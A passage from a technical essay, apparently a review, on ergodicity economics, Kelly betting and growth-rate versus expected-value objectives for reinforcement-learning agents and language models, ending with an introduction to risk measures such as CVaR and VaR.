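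Samuelson also objected that the growth argument assumes an infinite amount of time. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) likewise describes the growth maximiser's lead as guaranteed only in the infinite-time limit. Peters (2011) answers that real time can at least be long, whereas an ensemble average requires infinitely many parallel universes and there is only one. The strength of this answer depends on how long the growth maximiser must wait to be very likely ahead. That wait is roughly proportional to the square of the ratio of the noise to the difference in growth rates. After about 200 rounds of the coin toss, someone who never bets has a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes everything each round. In the investment example, the wait is centuries because the two portfolios have fairly similar growth rates.

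### Economists' other complaints

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reject the claim that expected utility theory implicitly assumes ergodicity. They argue that the theory ranks probability distributions, and that the ranking makes sense even if nobody receives the expected utility. A person can therefore use it for a decision they make only once. In their view, only Peters's own theory needs an ergodicity assumption. They are right about expected utility theory, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms refer to neither repetition nor averages over people. But the axioms leave the shape of the utility function open, and a designer who maximises expected reward has chosen a linear one without giving a reason.

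Ergodicity economics gives little insight into decisions that really are one-off, as Peters and Gell-Mann admit. They consider such cases rare and call the one-shot gamble an ill-conceived idea, because any loss limits what a person can do afterwards. Their example of a real one-shot gamble is a bet after which the player drops dead.

Doctor and colleagues also construct a case in which maximizing the growth rate leads to a terrible choice. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds. Under process A, each round certainly divides their wealth by 1,000, which leaves them with a thousandth of a cent. Under process B, each round multiplies their wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and divides it by $10^{200{,}000}$ otherwise. B leaves them with $10 million in more than 99.9% of cases. Yet A has the higher growth rate, because B's rare disaster lowers the average base-10 logarithm of wealth by 20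 per round.

The example is absurd, but it shows when a growth rate is informative. Half of the people who choose B would get through 6,900 rounds without a disaster. Until then, the growth rate reflects a disaster that most of them have not experienced. Rare enormous losses can make the expected logarithm misleading, just as rare enormous gains make expected money misleading. A developer should therefore compare the number of steps in a run with the time the rare event usually takes to occur.

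A further problem is that people spend money along the way. Doctor and colleagues mention parents who want to spend more while they raise children. Toda describes an investor who lives for three periods, earns an income, and must decide how much to consume and how much to invest. Standard economics has a method for this problem, and Toda doubts that ergodicity economics will produce one. Someone who literally followed a rule to maximise the growth of wealth would never spend any. The same problem arises for machines that have to deliver something useful at every step, because what they deliver can no longer compound.

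Toda's main criticism, that ergodicity economics is pseudoscience because it makes too few testable predictions, is weaker. Toda's own paper describes $\theta_{\text{growth}}$ as a testable implication, and experimenters in Copenhagen had already tested another.

Matthew Ford and John Kay make a more philosophical case in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023). They regard ergodicity economics as old-fashioned growth optimisation with "a new metaphysical justification", and they argue that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory. The mapping of Peters and Adamou does not contradict this, because it holds only for one kind of dynamics at a time. In expected utility theory, a person keeps the same utility function across situations, while a growth maximiser changes functions whenever the dynamics change.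 Ford and Kay conclude that any general theory of decisions needs psychology.

Oliver Hulme, Peters and nine colleagues replied in the same journal that the critique rests on a theoretical misunderstanding. They argue that uncertainty is still large in the conditions where their model applies, and that experiments have borne out the model's predictions, which differ from those of expected utility theory. But if the outcome is still very uncertain at realistic horizons, growth maximisers cannot defend their choice by saying that they are practically certain to come out ahead. They need another reason to accept the remaining risk, and that reason will probably involve what they want.

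### The Copenhagen experiments

Ergodicity economics predicts that the same person will be more cautious when gains and losses are multiplicative rather than additive. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. Eighteen people took part on two days and received 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) at the start of each. They first watched how nine images changed their wealth. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed amount of up to 428 kroner. On the other, each image multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor, from roughly a half to roughly two. They then lay in a brain scanner and chose 312 times a day between two gambles, each a fair coin toss between two images, without seeing the results. At the end of the day, ten of their chosen gambles, picked at random, determined their pay.

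The theory predicts a risk aversion (the $\gamma$ of the investment example) of 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. Meder and colleagues estimated most probable values of 0.15 and 1.15, and an average increase per person of 1.00 between the two days, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17. A cruder measure supports the theory less well. In 25 of the choices on each day, linear and logarithmic utility favour different gambles. Participants made the logarithmic choice 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted, but also 49% of the time on the additive day, when the theory predicts a clear preference for the linear choice.

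Doctor and colleagues, who saw an early version of the study, thought the analysis was wrong. Participants received only the final payout, so expected utility theory should apply to that payout and not to each choice separately. The result of a series of multiplications is also harder to work out than the result of a series of additions, and people tend to avoid gambles whose odds they cannot judge. This could have made participants more cautious on the multiplicative day for reasons unrelated to growth.

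A larger follow-up dealt with several of these complaints. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, preregistered their analysis, showed participants their wealth throughout, and updated it after each of 160 decisions per session. They paid participants in proportion to their final wealth. They recruited 68 people and analysed data from 58.

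| | Predicted risk aversion | 18 participants (Meder and colleagues) | 58 participants (Skjold and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive gambles | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Multiplicative gambles | 1 | 1.15 | 1.06 |

The 95% intervals in the second study run from −0.08 to 0.27 for additive gambles and from 0.66 to 1.46 for multiplicative ones. The estimate was higher for multiplicative gambles in all 58 people, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each person's estimates towards the group's average. Character also mattered, since people who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be more cautious in the other (correlation 0.44).

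These results are good evidence that people adapt to the dynamics, at least in a laboratory where they cannot lose their own money, but weaker evidence against economics in general. Skjold and colleagues, who include Peters, acknowledge that they tested one version of expected utility theory, in which each person has a single fixed function. Doctor and colleagues point out that economists have known about violations of expected utility for decades and that many now use other theories.

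In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022), Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues gave 81 people 80 choices each between bets whose outcomes were shown as plain numbers. Apart from ten easy checks, the two bets in a pair had equal expected values but different risks. Some participants saw a running clock, which was meant to make them decide more intuitively. The clock made no difference in the additive setting, but in the multiplicative setting those who saw it chose the safer, faster-growing bet more often (p = 0.00007). One weakness is that cash prizes went only to the six people with the most capital at the end. Such a contest rewards risk-taking, and participants with time to think may have noticed this and chosen riskier bets.

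Even perfect data on human choices would not settle what a machine should do. And if a machine's objective is inferred from those choices, a utility function fitted to additive gambles will probably make it take too much risk when its gains and losses compound.

### Payments at uncertain times

Sometimes no utility function can correct the average. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (Berman and Kirstein, 2021) studies gambles in which the payment is certain but its date is not. Suppose a job pays $100 and takes either one week or nine, with equal probability. The rate of pay is $100 a week in the first case and about $11 in the second, so the expected rate is about $56. But someone who does such jobs one after another earns $100 every five weeks on average, or $20 a week.

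In symbols, the two averages of a payment $\Delta x$ after a random time $t$ are

$$\Big\langle \frac{\Delta x}{t}\Big\rangle \;>\; \frac{\Delta x}{\langle t\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets stand for an expectation. The randomness is in the denominator, so Berman and Kirstein conclude that no transformation of wealth can make the two sides equal. The function would have to depend on the payment dates as well.

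Averaging the pay rates of individual jobs is a mistake because it counts a one-week job as much as a nine-week job, even though the worker spends nine times as long on the second. Dividing expected pay by expected time gives the right answer, and both are ordinary expectations. A developer makes the same mistake by computing the reward per step for each run and then averaging over runs of different lengths.

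Berman and Kirstein also reanalysed earlier experiments. A person who maximises the left-hand side should always prefer the uncertain date, while one who maximises the right-hand side should be indifferent. In an experiment with 196 students, the share who chose the safer option ranged from 37% to 73% across questions and tended to be higher when the gap between the two averages was larger. Neither rule predicts this pattern, though indifference is closer to the results than a consistent preference for risk.

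### Double or nothing

In a harsher gamble than the coin toss, a player stakes all their wealth each round, doubling it with probability 51% and otherwise losing everything. Mean wealth grows by 2% per round, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the mean is 1.22 times the original stake, but the probability of having any money left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Players who do have money left have 1,024 times their original stake. Someone who maximises expected wealth will still accept every round they are offered.

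Slight risk aversion is enough to make the player refuse the bet. With the utility function $x^{1-\gamma}$, the player accepts only if $0.51\times 2^{1-\gamma}>1$, so $\gamma$ must be below 0.03. A player with Cramer's square-root utility easily refuses, as does one with logarithmic utility, for whom losing everything is infinitely bad. These players still maximize expected utility, so the problem so far is linear utility. A defender of expected utility theory can add that anyone horrified by the gamble has learned that their own utility isn't linear.

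But logarithmic utility has the same problem if the game changes slightly. Suppose a player has 1,000 coins, and each round squares their wealth with probability 51% and otherwise leaves them with a single coin for good. The logarithm of wealth now either doubles or drops to zero, so its expectation grows by 2% per round. A player with logarithmic utility accepts every round, and after ten rounds has a 99.9% chance of having only one coin left.

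Karl Menger argued in 1934 that games of this kind rule out every utility function without an upper limit. Peters (2011) rejects the proof, partly because even the worst result in Menger's game pays more than six times the player's wealth, so buying a ticket is reckless only if it costs more than that. The squaring game doesn't have this defect, because the loser loses almost everything.

One way to make an agent refuse the 51% bet is to give its utility an upper limit. If a loss means zero utility, the agent will refuse at the latest when it has reached 51% of the maximum, because even a win could no longer make up for the risk. The drawback is that an agent close to its limit hardly cares about further gains. Ergodicity economics instead adapts the utility function to the game. Here the ergodicity transformation is the logarithm of the logarithm, and an agent using it rejects the bet. This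 is an advantage over a fixed logarithm, but only for a designer who knows the dynamics in advance.

For AI systems, the choice between the two theories is therefore less stark than the polemics suggest. A growth rate is also an expectation, of the logarithm or some other function of wealth, so the designer has to decide which function to use. If the people who bear the risk can say how much risk they want, their preferences should determine the function, and Samuelson's objection stands. If nobody has such preferences and gains compound for long enough, the growth rate is a sensible default. This may well be the case for a machine that has no attitude to risk and whose owner has none either.

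### When somebody receives the average

Sharing can also bring individual outcomes closer to the expectation. Peters and Gell-Mann acknowledge that an average over many people may matter to someone in a large group that pools its resources, but they set this case aside. In the coin toss, for example, several players could each stake everything on their own coin and divide their combined wealth equally after every round.

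With two players, the four equally likely results multiply each player's wealth by 1.5, 1.05, 1.05 and 0.6. The product of these factors is 0.992, so the players lose less than 1% over four typical rounds. With three players there are eight equally likely results, and the product is 1.5 × 1.2³ × 0.9³ × 0.6, or about 1.13, so each player's wealth grows by about 13% over eight typical rounds.

| Players who share | Growth rate per round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds (stake = 1) |
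|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.3% | 0.005 |
| 2 | −0.2% | 0.8 |
| 3 | +1.6% | 4.8 |
| 4 | +2.4% | 11 |
| 10 | +3.9% | 51 |
| No limit | +4.9% | 131 |

Each bet is as risky as before, but sharing evens out the players' results before the next round multiplies them, so an unlucky player no longer has to recover from a small base. As the group grows, each member's results approach the ensemble average, which was misleading for a lone player.

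The timing of sharing matters a great deal. If three players keep their wealth separate for 100 rounds and share only at the end, there is a 65% chance that none of them will have a profit to share.

Insurance works on the same principle. Suppose someone with $100,000 has a 1% chance each year of losing $90,000. The expected loss is $900, but the risk reduces the long-run growth rate of their wealth by 2.3 percentage points a year. Their wealth would grow faster with full insurance at any annual premium below about $2,280. An insurer with many such customers and enough reserves pays out close to $900 per customer each year, so both sides gain at any premium between those two amounts, ignoring the insurer's other costs.

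A company that operates many AI systems is in the insurer's position. If the owner of a large fleet of delivery robots replaces every robot that the crowd destroys, the direct route really does earn about 89 points per trip, minus 1% of the price of a new robot. It beats the safe route's 80 points per trip if a robot costs less than about 910 points. The ensemble average is the right objective for this owner, but the wrong one for somebody who owns a single robot and cannot afford another.

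A chatbot developer also has many runs to average over, while each user gets only one. In the earlier example, a chatbot's answers are worth 1 point in 99% of cases and −15 in the rest. Over a million answers, the developer can count on an average close to 0.84. If the points stood for money, the developer could leave every user with exactly 0.84 by collecting 0.16 points for each good answer and paying 15.84 to each person who got a bad one.

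Without such payments, the average describes the developer's results and not those of any user. Whether it is fair to add up gains and losses across people anyway is a separate question, on which the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls disagreed. Money may compensate for a failed order or a wasted afternoon, but it cannot compensate for a death caused by following bad medical advice.

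Pooling also requires that people's bad luck is mostly independent. If a single coin decides for everyone in some rounds of the coin toss, sharing doesn't help in those rounds, because all the players win or lose together. If this happens in more than about 48% of rounds, even an infinitely large group will lose its money in the long run. Users of the same AI model face the same problem when a faulty update reaches all of them at once. A compensation fund that could easily pay for scattered mistakes might then run out because everyone needs it at the same time.

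## Optimising the growth rate of a single run

An owner who cannot pool risks may prefer to maximise the growth rate of a single run. In the coin toss, the designer can do this by rewarding the agent for the change in the logarithm of its wealth instead of the change in wealth. This works because the rules for combining bets are known. Most of the research concerns tasks where nobody can write down the right function in advance.

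### How much to stake

Suppose the player stakes a fraction F of their wealth in every round. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5F and tails by 1 − 0.4F. The expected factor per round is

$$\tfrac12(1+0.5F)+\tfrac12(1-0.4F)=1+0.05F$$

This rises with F, so expected wealth is highest at F = 1. The expected change in log wealth is

$$g(F)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5F)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4F)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.1F-0.2F^2)$$

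The logarithm rises with its argument, so we can maximise 0.1F − 0.2F² instead. Its slope is 0.1 − 0.4F, which is zero at F = 0.25. A player who wants the fastest long-run growth should therefore stake a quarter of their wealth each time, which is called the *Kelly fraction*.

Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, derive the general formula. If the staked money is multiplied by $a$ with probability $p$ and by $b$ otherwise, the best fraction is

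$$f^*=\frac{p\,a+(1-p)\,b-1}{(a-1)(1-b)}$$

The numerator is the expected profit per unit staked, and the denominator is the possible gain times the possible loss. For the coin toss this gives 0.05/(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.25.

| Fraction staked | Growth of mean wealth per round | Growth of a typical run per round | Median after 1,000 rounds (start = 100) | Players ahead after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
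| 12.5% | +0.63% | +0.47% | 10,600 | 82% |
| 25% | +1.25% | +0.62% | 49,800 | 69% |
| 50% | +2.5% | 0 | 100 | 46% |
| 75% | +3.75% | −1.9% | 0.0000005 | 31% |
| 100% | +5% | −5.1% | about 10⁻²¹ | 14% |

Even at the best stake, a quarter of wealth, the mean grows faster than the typical run. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so a typical player gains 1.25% every two rounds, while the mean gains 1.25% every round. Baumann and colleagues (2023) call $1.006^T$ the expected return of the player who stakes a quarter and compare it with $1.05^T$ for the player who stakes everything. But 1.006 is the typical run's growth factor per round, and the mean's is 1.0125.

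### Misjudged odds and short horizons

The formula gives the best stake only if the odds put into it are correct. If a designer believes that a fair coin has a 55% chance of heads, the formula gives a stake of 47.5%, and the typical run grows by 0.12% per round, a fifth of the maximum rate. At a belief of 56%, the stake is 52% and the typical run shrinks. At a belief of 45%, the stake is 2.5% and the typical run also grows by 0.12% per round, but the swings from round to round are about 19 times smaller than with the 47.5% stake.

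This asymmetry is the main argument for *fractional Kelly*, staking only part of the calculated amount. In the coin toss, staking half the Kelly fraction keeps 75% of the growth and halves the swings. A full-Kelly player has a nearly 50% chance of being down to half their starting wealth at some point, even if they have estimated the odds correctly. For a half-Kelly player, the chance is about 12%.

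Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, choose how far to reduce the stake more systematically, by subtracting a variance penalty from the growth rate. Their example is an even-money bet that wins 75% of the time, for which the Kelly fraction is 50%. With a penalty weight of 1, the best stake falls to 20%. They say this gives up about 30% of the growth and reduces variance by nearly 90%, though their formulas give 38% and 86%. They also cite a result by Rising and Wyner that fractional Kelly betting with perfect information is equivalent to full Kelly betting with deliberately cautious estimates of the returns. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), which applies Kelly-style betting to statistical estimation, also recommends half-Kelly betting for its robustness in finite samples.

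The best growth rate also takes a long time to show. After 100 rounds of the coin toss, 31% of the players who stake a quarter of their wealth are still behind. A full-Kelly player needs about 3,500 rounds to have a 95% chance of being richer than a half-Kelly player. Hakobyan and Lototsky note that the Kelly strategy also minimises the time needed to reach a very distant target, but many machines will be taken out of service long before they reach one. If the horizon is short or the odds are uncertain, a designer loses little by choosing a smaller stake.

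### Training on log wealth

A learning algorithm has to estimate the expectation from a limited number of episodes, so algebra doesn't show what it will do. Baumann and colleagues therefore used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a popular algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, to train agents to choose the stake. They trained each agent for 100,000 episodes, then tested its policy in 100 runs of 1,000 rounds, with each run starting at 100.

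When the reward was the change in wealth, median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. When the reward was the change in log wealth, the median was 5,645 and the mean was 15,883.

Neither agent found the theoretical optimum for its own objective. The first staked too little, since always staking everything would give a median of about 10⁻²¹, lower than the agent's own. The second also staked too little. Its results were close to those of a constant 10% stake, which gives a median of about 5,400 and a mean of about 14,700, while a constant 25% stake gives a median of 49,800. Baumann and colleagues also mention that agents with log rewards sometimes get stuck at a stake of zero. Even so, the difference between the two agents' medians is far too large to be due to chance in testing.

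The first agent's low mean is more puzzling, since it was supposed to maximise the mean. When Baumann and colleagues tested the same policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,010, higher than the other agent's, because the larger test included a few runs with enormous winnings that small samples usually miss. For example, if one run in 2,000 ended with 96 million and the rest with nothing, the true mean would be 48,000, but a test of 100 runs would have a 95% chance of missing every winning run. Training had a thousand times as many episodes as the first test, so the agent probably came across such runs and learned to value risky stakes.

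Even a million runs may be far too few to estimate the mean. For a player who stakes everything for 1,000 rounds, the runs that supply most of the mean have around 714 heads, and fewer than one run in 10⁴² gets that many. In *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, Peters and Klein (2012) simulated how long the average of a limited number of runs keeps up with the true mean. Starting from 1, the average of ten runs typically fell behind the true mean by 1 after about 18 units of time, and the average of 1,000 runs after about 36. Each tenfold increase in the number of runs adds only about nine units, so the number needed grows exponentially with the length of the run. A developer who compares two policies by their mean can therefore get opposite rankings from a small test and a large one, while the median is much more stable.

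### Learning the transformation from data

In most tasks, nobody knows whether returns grow exponentially, linearly or in some other way. Baumann and colleagues estimate the right transformation of returns from a recorded run. They stretch the scale of returns where fluctuations are small and compress it where fluctuations are large, until steps have roughly the same variance everywhere. Statisticians call this a *variance-stabilising transformation*.

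1. Record the return after every step of a run. In the coin toss, the run uses a stake of 100%.
2. Plot the logarithm of each squared change in return against the return just before the change, and fit a smooth curve. For this they use LOESS, a method that fits a simple regression around each point, mostly from nearby data.
3. Convert the curve back into an estimate $v(u)$ of the squared fluctuations at return $u$, and compute $h(x)=\int^x du/\sqrt{v(u)}$.
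4. Train the agent as usual, but with the change in $h$ as the reward.

In the coin toss, a player with wealth $u$ gains $0.5u$ or loses $0.4u$. The typical size of a change is therefore about $0.45u$, and integrating $1/(0.45u)$ gives a multiple of the logarithm. This is the rule of Peters and Adamou from the previous section, with the size of the fluctuations estimated from data. But their rule also requires the drift to fit the fluctuations, and the method does not check this. It evens out the variance and relies on the rest of the process being regular enough.

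With the learned function, PPO reached a median of 17,517 and a mean of 956,884, which is better than it did with the exact logarithm. An approximation cannot be a better growth objective than the function it approximates, so the improvement probably came from luck or easier training. The authors say that the numbers vary between training runs and that only the broad pattern is consistent.

A transformation of the wrong shape can make an agent refuse a good bet. Baumann and colleagues also tried an exponential function that is popular in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. With its risk-averse form, the agent consistently staked nothing, which avoided losses but gave up the 0.62% per round that a better stake would earn. According to their analysis, the exponential suits returns that grow logarithmically over time, for example when a robot arm moves quickly towards a target and then makes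 finer and finer adjustments.

They then applied the learned transformation to two standard benchmarks using REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that plays a whole episode before it updates the policy. REINFORCE is convenient here because each episode supplies the recorded run needed for the first step. They changed the machines in the benchmarks between training and testing to see whether the policies were robust.

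In *cart-pole*, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Training episodes lasted 100 steps, and test episodes lasted 200 with a pole twice as long. The agent with the transformation came slightly closer to the maximum score of 200 than the ordinary agent. In *reacher*, a two-link robot arm has to follow a target, and one link was 1.5 times as long in the test. The ordinary agent received close to the lowest possible reward, while the agent with the transformation still performed well.

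The cart-pole result is hard to attribute to the transformation. Each step with the pole upright earns one point, so every change in return has the same size. The method should therefore produce a straight line, which only multiplies the rewards by a constant. With only five training runs per algorithm, chance could explain the small difference. The reacher result is more impressive. It suggests that evening out the rewards can help an agent cope with a changed machine, perhaps because such rewards are easier to learn from. But nothing compounds in that task either, so it does not test whether the method prevents ruin.

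The transformation also depends only on the return so far. A robot's risks usually depend on where it is, so two robots with equal returns may face very different dangers. Baumann and colleagues (2026) expect complex tasks to need a function that varies with the state and the action. Nobody has shown how to learn such a function alongside a policy that keeps changing the data the function depends on.

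### Mixing expected return with a geometric mean

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid the separate transformation by adding an estimate of the growth rate to the usual objective:

$$\max_\pi\Big\{(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big]+\lambda\, G_\pi\Big\}$$

Here $G_\pi$ is the time-average growth rate under policy $\pi$, and the weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 (only the expectation counts) to 1 (only growth counts). If the drift $\mu_i$ and the volatility $\sigma_i$ depend on the state $i$, a single run grows at the rate $\sum_i d_i(\mu_i-\sigma_i^2/2)$, where $d_i$ is the long-run share of time spent in state $i$. An agent in an unfamiliar environment knows none of these quantities, so the algorithm estimates growth from recent rewards.

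1. It adds up the rewards of $N$ consecutive steps.
2. It takes the $N$-th root of the size of this sum and puts the original sign back.
3. It combines the result with the ordinary discounted reward over the same steps, using the weight $\lambda$.
4. It updates its estimate of how valuable the chosen action was, and moves on to the next $N$ steps.

The second step resembles a *geometric mean*, the $N$-th root of a product of $N$ factors. The geometric mean gives the growth rate of a long run when each factor is a ratio of later to earlier wealth. Sheng and Baumann drop the ratio because it causes problems when returns are negative, so their estimate is no longer a growth rate. With $N=2$, for instance, multiplying all rewards by 100 multiplies the estimate by 10, whereas a growth rate would not depend on the units.

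The estimate is still useful because the root shrinks very large gains. For a single window of two coin tosses, its expected value is highest at a stake of about 32%, above the Kelly fraction but well below the 50% at which growth stops. Baumann and colleagues (2026) report that an agent with $\lambda=1$ learns a winning strategy.

The root shrinks large losses too. With $N=2$, a certain loss of 25 points counts as −5, and so does a 50% chance of losing 100 points, although the gamble loses twice as much on average. This makes the method a poor choice for anyone mainly worried about rare disasters.

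Sheng and Baumann tested the method on cart-pole with $N=5$ and on *Lunar Lander*, a simulated spacecraft landing, with $N=2$. They plotted the scores from 100 test episodes for each weight but did not tabulate them. The method beat ordinary multi-step learning at every weight above zero in Lunar Lander and at most of them in cart-pole, improving both the median and the mean. However, they describe the baseline as using overlapping windows and the new method as using separate ones in Lunar Lander, so part of the improvement there could have come from the windows.

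The algorithm currently works only with a finite list of actions, because it picks the action with the highest estimated value. A stake between 0 and 100% would have to be rounded to one of several options. The designer must also choose $N$ and $\lambda$. There is no theory for choosing the weight, and since the expected return and the growth estimate have different units, a weight that works in one task may not work in another.

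### Repeating the choice within an episode

In *temporal training*, the agent makes the same kind of choice several times per episode instead of once, and carries its wealth forward from each choice to the next. The reward and the algorithm stay the same. Verbruggen and colleagues tested this with two games.

In the first, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2, while a risky one doubles or halves it. The probability $p$ of halving determines which action is better. An agent that maximises expected wealth should switch to the safe action when

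$$2-1.5\,p_E=1.2,\quad\text{so } p_E\approx 53\%$$

and an agent that maximises growth should switch when

$$p_T\ln 0.5+(1-p_T)\ln 2=\ln 1.2,\quad\text{so } p_T\approx 37\%$$

Between these two *indifference points*, the objectives lead to opposite choices. At $p=45\%$, for example, the risky action multiplies mean wealth by about 1.33 per round but typical wealth by only 1.07, less than the safe action's 1.2.

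Verbruggen and colleagues trained 40 agents for each setting, each using a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates the value of every action. With one choice per episode, the agents switched close to 53%. When the choice was repeated, the switching point quickly moved towards 37%. This shows that using a neural network does not by itself correct the objective.

The second game resembles the coin toss. The agent chooses what share of its wealth to invest, and the investment either triples or shrinks to a fifth. Investing everything when the chance of winning exceeds about 29%, and nothing below that, maximises expected wealth. The Kelly fraction is only 2.5% when the chance is 30%, and 37.5% when the chance is even. Verbruggen and colleagues used *actor-critic* agents, in which one network picks the share and another estimates the expected reward. The agent picked a share once per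 episode, kept it for 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds, and received the total change in wealth as its reward. With one round, the agents roughly followed the all-or-nothing strategy. With more rounds, their choices moved closer to the Kelly fraction.

It is surprising that this works, because the reward is still the ordinary change in wealth, and investing everything maximises its expectation however many rounds there are. Verbruggen and colleagues argue that it works because typical outcomes dominate the agent's experience. Suppose the chance of winning is even and an agent invests everything for 20 rounds. On average, its wealth grows about 12,000-fold, but 87% of this average comes from episodes with at least 18 wins, and only one episode in 5,000 has that many. In a typical episode, the agent ends with 0.6% of its starting wealth.

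The method therefore works because the agent estimates the expectation badly. Many more episodes, or an algorithm that learns more from rare large rewards, could bring back the all-or-nothing strategy. A developer who wants growth should put the growth rate in the objective and not rely on the agent failing to learn the strategy that maximises its expected reward.

The deep Q-network in these experiments learned from unusually small batches of two examples, with a learning rate of 0.8, hundreds of times higher than is common for this kind of training. Verbruggen and colleagues also trained one agent for all probabilities at once, which took longer games, more episodes and much more effort to stabilise. Baumann and colleagues (2026) add that temporal training uses a fixed horizon and scale of wealth, and that an agent may struggle to learn how states develop over time in a complex environment.

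### Growth objectives for language models

All three methods have so far been tested only on small games and simple simulated machines, but some researchers have begun to train language models with growth objectives. *KellyBench* (2026) uses the change in log wealth as the reward for language-model agents that bet. In the largest application, *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), the company General Reasoning trained a language model with 120 billion parameters to work as a team of agents on long tasks. For tasks where the aim is to maximise wealth, such as trading, it uses a method it calls *Generalised Kelly Policy Optimisation*.

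The model makes 16 attempts at the same task, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The *advantage* of an attempt determines how strongly, and in which direction, it changes the model. If $X_i$ is the factor by which attempt $i$ multiplied its wealth, a pure Kelly objective would use $\ln X_i$ minus the group's average. This breaks down when an attempt loses everything, because its advantage is then minus infinity. Zarov and colleagues use

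$$A_i=\frac1\beta\left[\frac{X_i^{\beta}}{\frac1K\sum_j X_j^{\beta}}-1\right]$$

where $K$ is the number of attempts. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes the Kelly version. At $\beta=1$ it depends on wealth itself, and the agent is indifferent to risk. The advantage can never fall below $-1/\beta$. They chose $\beta=0.2582$, which sets the limit at about −3.9, the same as in GRPO, a common training method that compares attempts within a group. They then scale all advantages up by a factor of between 2 and 6.

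On Zarov and colleagues' training data, the new advantages ranked attempts in nearly the same order as the Kelly version would, with a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for GRPO. This is evidence that the formula works as intended, but not that the resulting agents end up richer or go bankrupt less often. They have promised a separate report on the method.

Because the advantage is limited, the formula does not exactly maximise the growth rate. With many attempts per group, it amounts to maximising the expected value of $X^\beta$, a power utility with a risk aversion of 0.74, compared with 1 for the logarithm. In the coin toss, this would lead to a stake of about 34%, which is only slightly too high. It would also mean turning down the 51% double-or-nothing bet from the previous section.

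But the two objectives lead to different choices when a bet adds 10% with probability 99% and loses everything otherwise. An agent with a logarithmic objective refuses it. An agent with $\beta=0.2582$ stakes everything on it again and again, because each round multiplies the expected value of $X^\beta$ by 0.99 × 1.1^0.2582, or about 1.015. After 1,000 rounds, fewer than one run in 20,000 has any money left. A finite penalty for ruin makes training stable, but it also allows enough small gains to outweigh the risk.

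## Optimising for bad outcomes and the worst case

A designer who mainly fears rare disasters can give bad outcomes more weight instead of maximising growth. A *risk measure* does this by reducing a distribution of returns to one number, which the agent maximises in place of the mean. The choice of measure matters because two measures that both sound cautious can lead to opposite decisions.

### Four risk measures

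The chatbot from the first section is a convenient test case. Its answers are worth 1 with probability 0.99 and −15 with probability 0.01, so its mean is 0.84, slightly better than a rival that scores 0.8 every time. In the formulas below, higher is better. (Much of the literature measures costs, which reverses the signs.)

The *entropic risk measure* of a return $X$ is

$$\rho_\gamma(X)=-\frac1\gamma\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\gamma X}\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[X]-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$$

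where a larger $\gamma$ means more aversion to risk and the approximation holds for small $\gamma$. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, trace its use in sequential decisions to a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson. With $\gamma=0.1$ the chatbot scores 0.61, well below its rival. With $\gamma=1$ it scores −10.4, because $e^{15}$ is over three million and swamps everything else. The result is therefore very sensitive to $\gamma$, and $\gamma$ depends on the units of the reward.

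*Value at risk* (VaR) is a quantile, the return that a run falls short of with probability at most α:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)=\sup\{z:\;P(X<z)\le\alpha\}$$

The chatbot's VaR at 5% is 1, the same as for a flawless chatbot, because its bad answers are rarer than one in twenty.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. It also has a variational form, which is easier to optimise:

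$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\sup_{z}\Big\{z-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-X)_+\big]\Big\}$$

Here $(z-X)_+$ is the shortfall below a threshold $z$, or zero if there is none, and VaR is a value of $z$ that attains the maximum. Among the worst 5% of the chatbot's answers, one in five is bad, so its CVaR is (−15 + 4)/5 = −2.2. The formula gives the same result with $z=1$, since the average shortfall is 0.16 and 1 − 0.16/0.05 = −2.2.

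*Spectral risk measures* allow any pattern of weights:

$$M_\sigma(X)=\int_0^1\sigma(u)\,q_X(u)\,du$$

where $q_X(u)$ is the return at quantile $u$ and the weights $\sigma(u)$ average 1. If they never increase from worse to better outcomes, the measure is averse to risk. Constant weights give the mean. A weight of 1/α on the worst fraction α and zero on the rest gives CVaR. Half of each gives the chatbot a score of −0.68.

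Shapiro and Li (2026) show in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that a tiny change in the distribution can move CVaR and many related measures by any amount, while VaR barely moves. If one answer in 10,000 were worth −10,000, the chatbot's CVaR at 5% would fall by 20 points and its VaR would stay at 1. This makes CVaR fragile if the extreme value is a measurement error, but if it is a real disaster, the developer needs to know about it and would miss it by looking only at VaR.

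### From CVaR to the worst case

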